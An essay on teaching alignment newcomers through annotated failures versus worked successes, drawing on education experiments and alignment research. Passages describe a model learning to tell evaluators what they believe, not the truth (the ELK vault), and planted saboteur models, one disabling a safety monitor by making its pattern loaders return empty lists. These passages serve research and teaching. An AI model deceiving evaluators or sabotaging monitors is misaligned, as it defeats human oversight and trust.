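# Do annotated catalogs of mistakes teach new alignment researchers better than worked successes?

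## What is being compared: annotated mistakes and worked successes

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers cannot train a system directly on their intentions, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a score, labelled examples or human ratings. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between that stand-in and the true objective. Newcomers learn the field through courses, fellowships and work alongside established researchers. Their teachers can show them failed proposals, with notes on why they failed, or successful work, laid out step by step. No controlled experiment appears to have compared the two methods on alignment trainees, so any answer has to draw on education research, training in other professions and what alignment programs already do.

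Failed proposals are much easier to find than confirmed successes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has studied how to get a model to report facts that it represents internally but that people cannot check. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest on the problem, ARC conceded that it could describe a failure case for every training strategy it had thought of. Confirmed successes are scarcer partly because so much alignment work is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the research as full of "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what a pile of correlated evidence implies about a system's safety. Existing successes also tend to hold only under narrow conditions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*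 (2026) measures progress on ten known failures with tests that are, by its own account, only proxies for how a deployed model behaves. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that solving a restricted problem of this kind does not establish any general guarantee.

### A failed proposal in three forms

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People watch the vault through a camera. They cannot follow the system's more complicated plans, and one of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine. The system predicts what the camera will show, so the tampering must figure somewhere in its calculations. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer. A trainee who met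 the obvious proposal without any comment would read something like this:

> Collect situations simple enough that human evaluators can tell what happened. Ask the model questions about them, and reward it for each answer the evaluators judge true. Once it does well, ask it about situations the evaluators cannot follow.

Nothing here tells the trainee whether this is a recommended method or a warning. The second form adds a bare verdict:

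> This proposal fails.

This is verdict-only feedback, which marks the plan as wrong without explaining why. It may stop the trainee from adopting the plan, but a reasonable trainee could still conclude that the evaluators were careless or that there were too few examples, and fixing either problem would not remove the flaw.

The third form is the annotated one, and its notes have to explain where the plan fails. Training on these rewards could produce either of two models. Christiano and colleagues' "direct translator" turns what the system has worked out about the vault into an answer. Their "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. The two models respond as follows when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

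| What happened | Evaluators' judgment | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes, earns the reward | Yes, earns the reward |
| A thief plainly took it | No | No, earns the reward | No, earns the reward |
| A perfect fake has replaced it | Yes (mistaken) | No, earns nothing | Yes, earns the reward |

The failure comes from cases where a fake fools the evaluators. If the training data leave these cases out, the honest and dishonest models earn identical rewards, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the data include them with the evaluators' mistaken labels, the dishonest model earns more.

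Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved general versions of both halves of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their theorems cover "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best-rewarded answers however circumstances change. If evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluator. This second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no estimate of how often a real training run would go wrong.

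The hidden assumption is that "true" and "judged true by evaluators" are the same target. A good note would also explain why sensible people make this assumption. Christiano and colleagues found the plan plausible at first sight because the system already has to understand the scene to predict the video, and translating that understanding seems the most natural way to answer a question. Friedl and colleagues also show formally that for an agent with enough capability and information, the honest answers and the true answers coincide, so rewarding truth looks like a way of rewarding honesty.

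According to the last note, a repair must favor the direct translator by some means that the simulator cannot match. In one attempted repair, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An onlooker who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong, so a model that imitates the onlooker answers wrongly and loses reward. A model that checks for all hundred, as a very thorough person would, loses no reward, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. ARC suspects that better data alone will never be enough, and that training has to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

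Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried another repair on a small scale. During training they told the model how suggestible the evaluator behind each reward was, and after training they told it that the evaluator was strict. The model had to judge a user's answers to one-digit sums, under a reward that often paid it for agreeing with wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, though in three of the nine training runs the model still tended to agree with the user. This is a partial gain on a toy task, and a trainee could learn a fair amount by working out why it falls short of the vault.

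"Failed" has an unusual meaning here. Christiano and colleagues drop a strategy as soon as someone describes a counterexample, meaning a coherent case, however unlikely, in which the proposal's stated conditions are met and the result is still wrong. A plan can fail by that standard and still work tolerably on today's models. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which strong models, trained on a weaker model's labels, corrected some of the weaker model's errors. A failed alignment proposal is a plan with a serious objection that nobody has answered, whereas an algebra mistake in a classroom experiment is simply wrong. A catalog that treats the two as the same kind of mistake would mislead its readers.

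### A success with a known answer

Confirming a success in alignment is easiest when somebody knows the right answer beforehand. In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden goal or behavior in a language model and other people, who do not know what it is, go looking for it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a game at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Laid out as a worked success, a step-by-step account of work that reached its aim, it would go roughly like this:

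1. Build the culprits. The team instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and recorded its responses. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained copies of the model on what was left. This gave three saboteurs, one of which also trained on invented documents describing its sabotage.
2. Add two models with no sabotage training, so that an auditor who accuses everyone does badly.
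3. Run the company's usual automated audit on all five. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions.
4. Hand the results to a human auditor who does not know which model is which, with a limit of two hours.
5. Compare the auditor's judgments with the truth.

The auditor got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. In one conversation it used as evidence, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model's fix made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists.

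Step 4 matters because the automated audit alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but the agent lost those flags when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations, many of them odd in milder ways. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A teacher presenting this success therefore has to decide whether to include the automated audit's failure.

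A worked success should also state the result's limits. One is that the team did not train the saboteurs to hide. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by building 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, and training them not to confess. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%, while adding one meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%.

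### Four separate questions

Suppose one class of trainees studies the annotated diamond proposal, another studies the audit, and the first class does better on a test. The difference in subject alone might explain the gap, since the diamond proposal is a theoretical argument about training and the audit is an experiment about detection. Even when the subject is the same, comparing mistakes with successes tends to involve three other questions.

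A worked example is a problem presented with its full solution for study. An erroneous example is a worked example containing a mistake for the learner to find, explain or correct. To isolate the effect of this difference in content, both kinds of example would need to cover the same problem and have notes of similar length and quality.

It can also matter whose mistake it is. A trainee who thinks up the evaluator-approval plan alone, believes in it for a day and then hears the fake-diamond objection has had a different lesson from one who reads that objection in a catalog. Catalogs contain other people's mistakes, so evidence that people learn from their own does not automatically support using catalogs.

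Explanation can also vary, and it is the only difference between the three forms of the diamond proposal. If a program compares an annotated catalog of mistakes with successful papers that have no notes, and new researchers learn more from the catalog, the notes may be the reason. Annotated successes might have taught them as much or more.

Finally, a teacher can present examples alone or in pairs. A pair sets a wrong solution beside a right one for the same problem, so the learner can see exactly where they differ. Such pairs are easy to make in algebra, but the diamond proposal has no accepted solution to pair it with. The closest substitute is a later proposal that survives one more counterexample. A program that wants true pairs will probably have to build them from narrower problems, such as by pairing an audit that missed a planted behavior with one that found it.

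### What trainees might gain

Programs may also differ in what they want trainees to learn, and one such skill is spotting flaws in other people's proposals. A grader could use Christiano and colleagues' standard for counterexamples: the model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must "know" that the answer is wrong. A fair test would also include proposals with no known serious flaw, so that a trainee can't get full marks by condemning everything. Treutlein and colleagues included two models without sabotage training for the same reason.

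Another outcome is avoiding flaws, meaning that trainees' own plans do not repeat a mistake they have studied. Remembering a story may not be enough for this. An example from Friedl and colleagues would make a good test of transfer, which means applying what was learned to problems unlike those studied. A model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The flaw is the same as in the vault example, but there is no diamond or camera to help trainees recognize it.

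The field probably most needs trainees to learn to invent better proposals, ones that answer known objections without immediately raising new ones. This outcome also takes the longest to measure. Trainees may not develop all these abilities together. One could become a sharp critic but never propose anything, or avoid every mistake in the catalog by proposing only safe, dull ideas.

### Reading an effect size

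Education experiments usually report their results as an effect size, which puts tests with different scales on a common one. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sets out the calculation. Take the difference between two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread within the groups. The result is Cohen's *d*. Small samples tend to exaggerate it, so researchers multiply by a correction to get Hedges' *g*:

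g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With ten in each, the correction takes about 4% off. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, g = 0.136 means that the averages differ by about two points.

The number becomes easier to picture as a contest between two learners, one drawn at random from each group. Assume that scores in both groups follow the bell-shaped normal curve with the same standard deviation, σ. The gap between the two learners' scores then averages gσ. Because both scores vary, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The chance that the learner from the higher-scoring group wins is therefore

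P = Φ(g/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve lying below x. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes in skewed data, gives the same conversion for *d*. No effect at all gives 50%, a coin toss. An effect of 0.136 gives 54%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%.

Psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary, and that an effect of only 0.1 could matter a great deal if it meant fewer suicides. For a training program, whether 54% is worth having depends on what the catalog costs to make and which ability the test measured. Four extra wins in a hundred at spotting flaws are not evidence of a gain at inventing proposals.

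## Theories of what learners get from wrong and right examples

Whether trainees learn more from studying mistakes or successes depends partly on how they think while studying them. Psychologists have several theories about this, which differ most on beginners.

### Too much to hold in mind

Cognitive load theory starts from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few unfamiliar items. Experts get around this limit by treating a familiar pattern as a single item. Because beginners know few such patterns, searching for a solution leaves them little capacity to notice why it works, a problem that a worked example avoids by showing them the solution.

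Studying a mistake brings back some of the mental effort that a correct solution saves. To follow the failed diamond proposal, a newcomer has to keep in mind the training plan, the two models it could produce, the fake that fools the evaluators and the reward each model receives. Someone still unsure how rewards shape a model may get lost before reaching the flaw, or remember the plan and forget that it fails. The theory therefore predicts that novices will learn more from correct solutions, at least at first.

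As learners gain knowledge, this advantage should shrink and then reverse, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. In its usual form, according to Likourezos and Kalyuga, experienced learners do better solving problems than studying worked examples, because the examples repeat what they know and still take effort to read. In an experiment with mechanical engineering material, Kalyuga and colleagues (2000) found that novices learned more from diagrams with a narrated explanation than from diagrams alone. After intensive training sessions, the narration hindered their learning. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, from the Chartered College of Teaching, describes an experiment in which line-by-line translations and notes helped novices with Shakespeare, while experts did better with the text alone. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, from Learning and the Brain,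 reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people.

These experiments varied how much help learners got, not whether the examples were right or wrong, so the prediction about mistakes extends the theory beyond what they tested. They bear more directly on annotation, since notes that help a beginner might slow down an experienced researcher. Expertise is also narrow, so a trainee with ten years of programming experience may still be a novice at finding counterexamples to a training plan.

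### Knowing what to avoid

Experts also know a great deal about what doesn't work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this "negative expertise" in 1994 and argued that it keeps experts from starting down bad paths. In 2005, the education researchers Fritz Oser and Maria Spychiger defined negative knowledge more fully as knowledge of what something is not, how it does not work, and which strategies fail and why. One of their examples comes from a hospital in Nepal, where a local doctor introduces visiting physicians to "Seven easy ways to kill a newborn infant (without even trying)". The list includes feeding infants buffalo milk and examining them with unwashed hands.

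According to the proposed mechanism, people who make an error remember the episode and what they concluded from it. The memory returns when a similar situation comes up, and it leads them to stop or keeps them from starting. If this is right, studying failures should help more with spotting and avoiding flaws than with inventing proposals. A taxi driver who knows that roadworks have jammed Broadway still has to find another route. The theory also implies that errors teach more when they are explained, because a trainee who doesn't know why a plan failed can't tell which later plans share the flaw.

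It is less clear that one person's alarm can be passed to another. Oser and Spychiger trace negative knowledge mainly to experience and think regret and correction help build it. A physician who reads the hospital's list has not made those mistakes, so has no reason to regret them. Trainees reading a catalog of other people's proposals are in the same position.

There is little direct evidence for the theory, and Minsky did no experiments on it. *Negative expertise* (Gartmeier, Lehtinen and colleagues, 2011) treats negative knowledge as part of what lets professionals avoid errors, and compares it among elder care nurses at three levels of experience. In interviews before one study of elder care nursing, some people found "What should be avoided?" hard to answer until they had thought more generally about the patient's diagnosis. This suggests that people remember what to avoid together with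 the situations where it applies, so a catalog that lists only prohibitions may leave out the context that would help readers recall them.

Brodbeck and colleagues (1992) found no significant difference between novice and expert computer users in the total number of errors. Novices made far more errors from lack of knowledge, while experts more often applied a routine in the wrong place. Negative knowledge could plausibly prevent errors that come from lack of knowledge but do little about misapplied routines.

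### Near misses

An alarm is only useful if it goes off in the right cases. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, worked on a version of this problem around 1970 in *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, using programs that learned concepts from scenes built out of toy blocks. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* describes a three-step procedure in which the program takes one known instance as the definition, loosens the definition to cover other instances, and then tightens it to exclude near misses.

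A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single essential feature. Suppose a program learning to recognize arches receives an example of one, with two upright blocks and a third across the top. It then receives the same three blocks with the uprights touching, labelled "not an arch". Only the gap between the uprights has changed, so an arch must need one. A heap of blocks isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program can't determine which differences matter.

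Treutlein and colleagues' audit at Anthropic contains something close to a near miss. The automated audit alone missed two saboteurs that a person caught by reading conversations from the same results. Comparing the two attempts suggests that reading the conversations was the step that mattered, which would be less clear from either attempt alone.

### How much a failure rules out

A small calculation shows why closeness matters so much. It is an illustration only and describes no real audits. Suppose that four yes/no features might decide whether an audit finds a planted behavior:

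- a person reads the conversations;
- the auditor can see the training data;
- the auditor has more than an hour;
- the auditor knows what type of behavior to look for.

A trainee has to work out the rule for a successful audit from audits labelled only "success" or "failure". For each of four yes/no features, the rule may require "yes", require "no", or ignore the feature, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules.

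Suppose the first audit has "yes" on all four features and succeeds. The rule then can't require a "no" on any feature, so each feature has two options left, and 2⁴ = 16 rules remain. If the same audit had failed, it would have eliminated those 16 rules and left 65. The later rows of the table start from the first success.

| What the trainee has seen | Rules left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, no success | 65 | 81 − 16 |
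| One success | 16 | 2⁴ |
| That success and a near miss | 8 | The rule must require the one feature that changed |
| That success and a failure differing in three features | 14 | Only the two rules that ignore all three features drop out |
| That success and a second success differing in three features | 2 | The rule must ignore all three, leaving one feature undecided |

A failure is most informative when shown beside a success that it almost matches. Such a near miss rules out half of the sixteen possibilities, while a distant failure rules out only two. But in this case, the most informative second example is another success that looks very different from the first.

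Successes and failures also rule out different wrong rules. Suppose the true rule requires "yes" on the first two features and ignores the others. After the first success, further successes can show only that the last two features don't matter, which leaves four possible rules. Failures after the first success can show only that the first two features matter, which also leaves four. Four well-chosen audits are enough to identify the rule: the first success, a second success that differs in both irrelevant features, and one near miss for each required feature. Without any successes, the trainee could study all twelve kinds of audit that fail under this rule and still have nine possible rules left.

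The University of Edinburgh documented a version of Winston's program that keeps two descriptions of an arch. One begins as a copy of the first example, and the other begins empty. The program then prompts for examples and near misses until the two descriptions agree.

People can use a similar strategy called conservative focusing, which the psychologist Jerome Bruner and two students described in their study of how people test hypotheses. The learner starts from a known positive case and changes one feature at a time. In the audit example, each change halves the number of remaining rules, whether the new audit succeeds or fails.

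### Where the calculation breaks down

In the calculation, each example has only a label, and annotation adds information. The distant failure left 14 rules, but a correct note saying that it failed because nobody read the conversations would cut them to eight, the same number that a near miss leaves. So a good note can partly make up for the lack of a close success, which is a common problem in alignment.

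Notes can make successes more informative too. A note that correctly stated which features a success needed, and which it didn't, would leave the learner with only one possible rule. Such a note is harder to write than one explaining a failure, because the annotator has to know every requirement instead of identifying one that was missing. This may be a practical reason to start with failures, even if an ideal annotated success would teach more.

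The examples are also hard to choose. Murdock (1997) summarizes Winston's work as showing that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples can be enough to teach a concept. The person selecting those examples knows what an arch is, but nobody has equivalent knowledge of a complete solution to the diamond problem, so nobody can be sure that a proposal is only one feature away from working. The calculation also assumes that the learner tracks every surviving rule perfectly, and a trainee trying to keep track of 14 soon reaches the limits of working memory.

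The most serious problem is that real proposals do not come with a fixed list of features. The failed diamond plan depends on treating "true" and "judged true by evaluators" as the same thing. A trainee who hasn't yet separated the two ideas won't see this as a feature of the plan, so they can't find it by elimination.

### Learning to see the features

Comparison can help people notice such distinctions. The psychologists Schwartz and Bransford describe an experiment in which adults had to learn names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. One group first spent 12 minutes copying the letters, and another spent 10 minutes comparing each letter with every other. Those who compared the letters then learned the names faster, while those who copied them did no better than people who had not seen the letters before.

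Schwartz and Bransford (1998) tested the idea on harder material in *A Time for Telling*. Students learned eight findings about human memory, one of which was that people recall the typical events of a visit to the doctor better than the unusual ones. Each student found and graphed the important patterns in simplified data from one set of experiments, then read a summary of a second set with the graphs already drawn. Half the class had the two sets swapped. Everyone then heard the same lecture on all eight findings, and a week later they predicted the results of an experiment they had not seen.

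The 21 students who finished mainly used the findings whose data they had analyzed. But on a true-false quiz, they averaged 93% and did well on both sets of findings. A program that quizzed its trainees on the catalog could miss this kind of difference.

Students did the work at home, so those graphing data may have spent longer on it. Other experiments in the paper make this explanation less likely, since analyzing cases before a lecture also beat both summarizing a relevant text before the lecture and analyzing the cases twice with no lecture. Schwartz and Bransford propose that comparing cases shows learners that a difference exists, but that someone still needs to tell them why it matters. This suggests putting a catalog's explanatory note after the comparison. None of the cases were mistakes, so the experiment supports using contrast but not errors in particular.

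### Getting stuck and explaining

Other theories attribute the benefit to what the learner does. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analyzed about 125 hours of physics tutoring, focusing on impasses, moments when a student gets stuck, makes an error and notices it, or takes the right step while expressing doubt. An impasse shows students that they are missing something, which should push them to look for it.

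The researchers checked whether students who had missed a principle on a test before the tutoring used it on the test afterwards. The results below cover four principles.

| What happened in the tutoring | Students who gained the principle |
|---|---|
| The student reached an impasse | 33 of 62 (53%) |
| The tutor took the step | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| The student took the right step without apparent doubt | 2 of 19 (11%) |

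Nobody assigned students to get stuck, so these figures show an association. Many of the confident correct steps also came from one problem whose wording revealed the answer. Even so, the last row is a warning for anyone writing a catalog, because a reader who simply agrees with a clear account of someone else's mistake never reaches an impasse. Hiding the note until the reader has tried to find the flaw might produce an impasse. Productive failure, a design in which learners try a problem before a teacher shows them the solution, relies on a similar idea.

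Most features of the tutors' explanations had no detectable link with learning, although the samples were small. One exception was an equation of motion, where students gained more often if the tutor explained why the students' version of the equation was wrong. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that tutors let a student get stuck, ask the student for an explanation, and supply one only if the student can't.

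That advice draws on research into self-explanation. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-explanations*, recorded students thinking aloud as they studied worked mechanics problems. The better problem solvers often explained when and why each step applied. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up, proposes that this fills gaps in the learner's understanding of the principles. The original study had only eight students, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *Chi et al.*, and it compared good students with poor ones, so ability could account for part of the difference. It also used correct examples. An error might prompt a trainee to explain more, but a teacher could get the same effect by asking "why does this step work?" about a success.

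Memory research gives a stronger reason to doubt catalogs. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021), in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, review experiments in which people guess an answer, usually wrongly, before seeing the right one. Guessing improves later recall, but learners have to make the errors themselves. In one of the experiments, hearing someone else's errors did not help. Feedback also has to include the correct answer, because being told only that a guess is wrong does not help. In a catalog of failed alignment proposals, the errors are other people's, and often nobody knows the correct answer. Most of this work concerns word pairs and simple facts, however, and a trainee can understand why a plan fails without knowing a better one. Still, the findings are a reason to have trainees commit to a judgment before they read each annotation. Learners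 are also poor judges of which method works better. In one of the reviewed studies, people tended to rate error-free study as more effective just after they had learned more by making errors.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories conflict most over which examples a beginner should see first. Cognitive load theory favors a correct solution alone, because a pair of examples gives the beginner more to keep in mind. Theories of contrast favor a success beside a near miss, because a learner can't tell from one example which of its features matter. A short, heavily annotated pair might satisfy both, if the notes do enough of the comparing for the beginner. The theories agree more about unexplained errors, which they predict will mainly help people who can already work out what went wrong.

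The table gives each theory's predictions for alignment training. Several of them go beyond what the original experiments tested, especially those about advanced learners.

| Theory | Novices | Advanced learners | Explained errors | Unexplained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Learn more from correct solutions at first | Gain little from familiar solutions and more from solving problems or finding flaws | Notes help novices but may slow experts | Overload novices, but give experts useful practice |
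| Negative knowledge | Learn basic things to avoid, though less well from other people's errors | Add finer warnings to those they have, but may still misapply routines | Help trainees recognize when a warning applies | Leave a vague warning that is hard to apply |
| Contrast | Gain most from a success beside a near miss, with an explanation afterwards | Can learn from looser comparisons because they already notice more features | Can help even without a close success | Help mainly beside a success that they almost match |
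| Impasse and self-explanation | Gain by getting stuck, if someone supplies the explanation they can't find | Gain only from flaws subtle enough to make them stop | Work best after the learner has tried to explain the flaw | Help learners who can find the flaw themselves |

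## Classroom and laboratory experiments with wrong and right worked examples

Psychologists have tested these predictions on material much simpler than alignment research, mostly fractions, decimals, algebra and probability. In a typical experiment, one group of students works with examples that contain mistakes, another group studies correct examples or solves problems, and both then take the same test. Several of the best-known experiments compared wrong examples with ordinary practice problems rather than with correct examples, so they don't directly show whether a catalog of mistakes teaches better than a set of worked successes.

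### Beginners and better-prepared students

In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl asked university students to explain worked solutions to probability problems in writing. Some students received only correct solutions, while others received a set in which half contained errors. Wesenberg and colleagues (2022) report in *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* that students with little prior knowledge learned more from correct solutions alone, while better-prepared students learned more from the mixture. The better-prepared students' gain appeared on problems quite unlike the ones they had studied. The difference between the two groups is roughly what the expertise reversal effect would predict.

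Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) add in *Refuting Misconceptions* that the weaker students did learn from wrong solutions when the researchers highlighted the errors. Highlighting is about the simplest form of annotation, and it seems to have spared beginners from having to find the errors themselves, which they could not do.

Heemsoth and Heinze found a similar split in 2014. They taught sixth-graders to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons, using either correct or wrong examples. Students with wrong examples came to understand wrong strategies better, but only those who already knew a lot about fractions also got better at fractions. Those who knew little did better with correct examples. Wesenberg and colleagues point out that this difference by prior knowledge comes from comparing the top and bottom quarters of the class, and that an analysis using everyone's scores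 found no significant link between prior knowledge and the better type of example. Große and Renkl's result is stronger because it did use every student's score.

The first finding is directly relevant to catalogs of mistakes because some of these students learned to recognize bad strategies without getting better at the task.

### Mixing wrong examples with right ones

In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin (2009) randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-graders to compare either two correct examples or a correct example with an incorrect one. Students who saw the incorrect example learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more about correct ideas, such as how large a decimal is, while explaining the examples. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published the experiment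 in 2012, and later researchers have often cited it as evidence for using incorrect examples.

Durkin's follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), did not confirm the earlier result. It assigned 342 students of the same age to three groups. One group compared wrong and right examples directly, another studied them one at a time, and the third studied only right examples, also one at a time. The students worked in pairs for about two hours, answering questions that asked for explanations. Overall, the groups did not differ in their grasp of concepts, their use of procedures or how often they made errors based on misconceptions.

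The one difference was among students who began with few misconceptions. Those who saw wrong and right examples in sequence ended up with better procedural knowledge than those who compared them directly. Durkin suggests that comparison may overwhelm some students. This result fits poorly with the theories of contrast, but cognitive load theory would have predicted trouble mainly for the students who knew least. After the lessons, about 36% of students were still highly confident when they made errors.

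The follow-up was not an exact repeat, because its correct-only group did not compare examples, but it was more than four times as large as the original. Anyone counting published studies would probably miss it. Wesenberg and colleagues list seven studies that compared a mixture of wrong and right examples with right ones alone, and the mixture did better in six. Their list includes the published version of the 74-student experiment but not the 342-student dissertation.

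Another of the seven, *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013), reports two experiments in ordinary algebra classes that used the Algebra I Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students through equations. In one experiment, 64 students worked with correct examples, incorrect examples or both, scattered among their usual problems. Every group had to explain what each example did and why it was right or wrong. This made the comparison unusually clean, because the groups did about the same amount of explaining and differed mainly in whether their examples contained errors. Students who saw only wrong examples understood the concepts better afterward than those who saw only right ones. The mixed group scored slightly higher than the wrong-example group, but not significantly so. Each group had only 21 or 22 students, so these results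 need support from larger studies.

*Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency* (García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment in Spain, in which 85 children had six weekly sessions of word problems. Each problem followed an example with the same structure. In two classes the examples were always correct, and in two others they often contained errors for the children to find and fix. On a ten-point scale, scores rose from 5.14 to 6.22 in the classes with errors and from 5.65 to 5.72 in the others. After adjustment for scores on the first test, the gap was 0.87 points and statistically significant.

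But the children with correct examples knew the examples were correct and only had to solve the next problem, which they could do by copying the operations. The other children had to study the examples closely and write down what they had learned from the errors. García Olivares and colleagues acknowledge that this extra reflection could explain the result.

### Tests on the day and tests later

The case for wrong examples rests partly on experiments in which they showed no benefit on an immediate test, taken right after the lesson, but helped on a delayed test days or weeks later. An immediate test measures what students can do while the material is fresh, so it can miss a benefit that appears later.

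Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, taught decimals online to 208 middle school students. Students that age often believe, wrongly, that a decimal with more digits must be larger, so that 0.34 is more than 0.9. One group had to identify, explain and correct errors made by a fictional student, while the other solved matching problems with feedback. The students who worked on errors did better on the delayed test and were better at judging whether their own answers were right. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, the delayed benefit held for students at different levels of ability, though the students who worked on errors liked the lesson less.

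McLaren, Adams and Mayer repeated the experiment in 2015 with a larger sample of 11- to 13-year-olds. Once again, the students who corrected errors did significantly better on the delayed test but not on the immediate one, and prior knowledge made no significant difference. Perhaps the software's step-by-step guidance helped weaker students, as highlighting had in Große and Renkl's experiment.

A benefit that appears only later could arise because students who corrected errors forgot less, or because they learned more from the immediate test and the lessons that followed. The test scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The delayed test is still the more relevant one for alignment trainees, because a warning from a catalog is useful only if the trainee remembers it months later when writing a proposal.

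In both decimal experiments, the other group solved problems. In 2016, McLaren and different colleagues compared wrong examples with correct ones and found no learning advantage for the wrong ones. So the decimal results support correcting errors over the amount of ordinary practice the other group did, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing errors over successes.

Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also used practice problems as the comparison, but they studied adults. They analyzed results from 75 Canadian undergraduates who had taken no university mathematics. Each student had 20 minutes to work through six fraction problems on a computer. For 39 students, every problem began with a fictional character's wrong answer, and the student had to identify the error from three options before solving the problem. The other 36 solved the same problems without seeing a wrong answer. Both versions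 of the program offered hints and immediately showed whether each response was correct.

Both groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.34, meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). The Bayes factor was 2.82, meaning that the results were 2.82 times as likely if wrong examples made no difference as if they made one. This is only weak evidence that wrong examples made no difference, weaker than a reader would expect from the title of the conference version, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues' *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*.

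Prior knowledge had the opposite effect from the one in Große and Renkl's experiment. Students who started with low scores gained 5.6 points out of 18 with wrong examples and 3.5 without. Students who started with high scores gained 1.0 with them and 2.0 without. The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong examples narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and the stronger students had started near 15 out of 18, which left them little room to improve. The final test came straight after the lesson, so this experiment could not have detected a delayed benefit like the one McLaren, Adams and Mayer found.

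### Hard errors, and errors that come first

Mistakes also vary in how hard they are to find. *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (Beege, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) tested 128 novice programming students on examples with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. Syntactic errors are faults in the code's structure, such as a missing bracket, while semantic errors are faults in its logic, so the code may run but do the wrong thing. The students found and fixed syntactic errors fairly accurately, and this was associated with better learning. They rarely found the semantic errors, which had no effect on what they learned.

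Flaws in alignment proposals, such as the one in the first diamond plan, are much more like semantic errors. If Beege and colleagues' result carries over, beginners asked to find the flaw in such a plan would often learn nothing unless they were then given a note or a hint.

Wesenberg and colleagues asked whether wrong or right examples should come first. They taught 83 university students three shortcuts from Vedic mathematics, a system almost none of them had heard of. One shortcut is for multiplying two-digit numbers. To find 61 × 26, students multiply the tens digits (6 × 2 = 12), add the two diagonal products (6 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 38), multiply the units digits (1 × 6 = 6), and combine the results as 1,200 + 380 + 6 = 1,586. The wrong example for this shortcut left out one diagonal product and carried digits to the wrong place.

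All the students saw an explanation, a correct example and a wrong example for each shortcut, with up to two minutes for each. Headings marked the examples as correct or erroneous without explaining why, and students were told to work out the reasons themselves, though wrong examples always had a correct one nearby. Half the students saw the correct example first and half saw the wrong one first. For half of each group the two examples used the same problem, and for the rest they used different ones.

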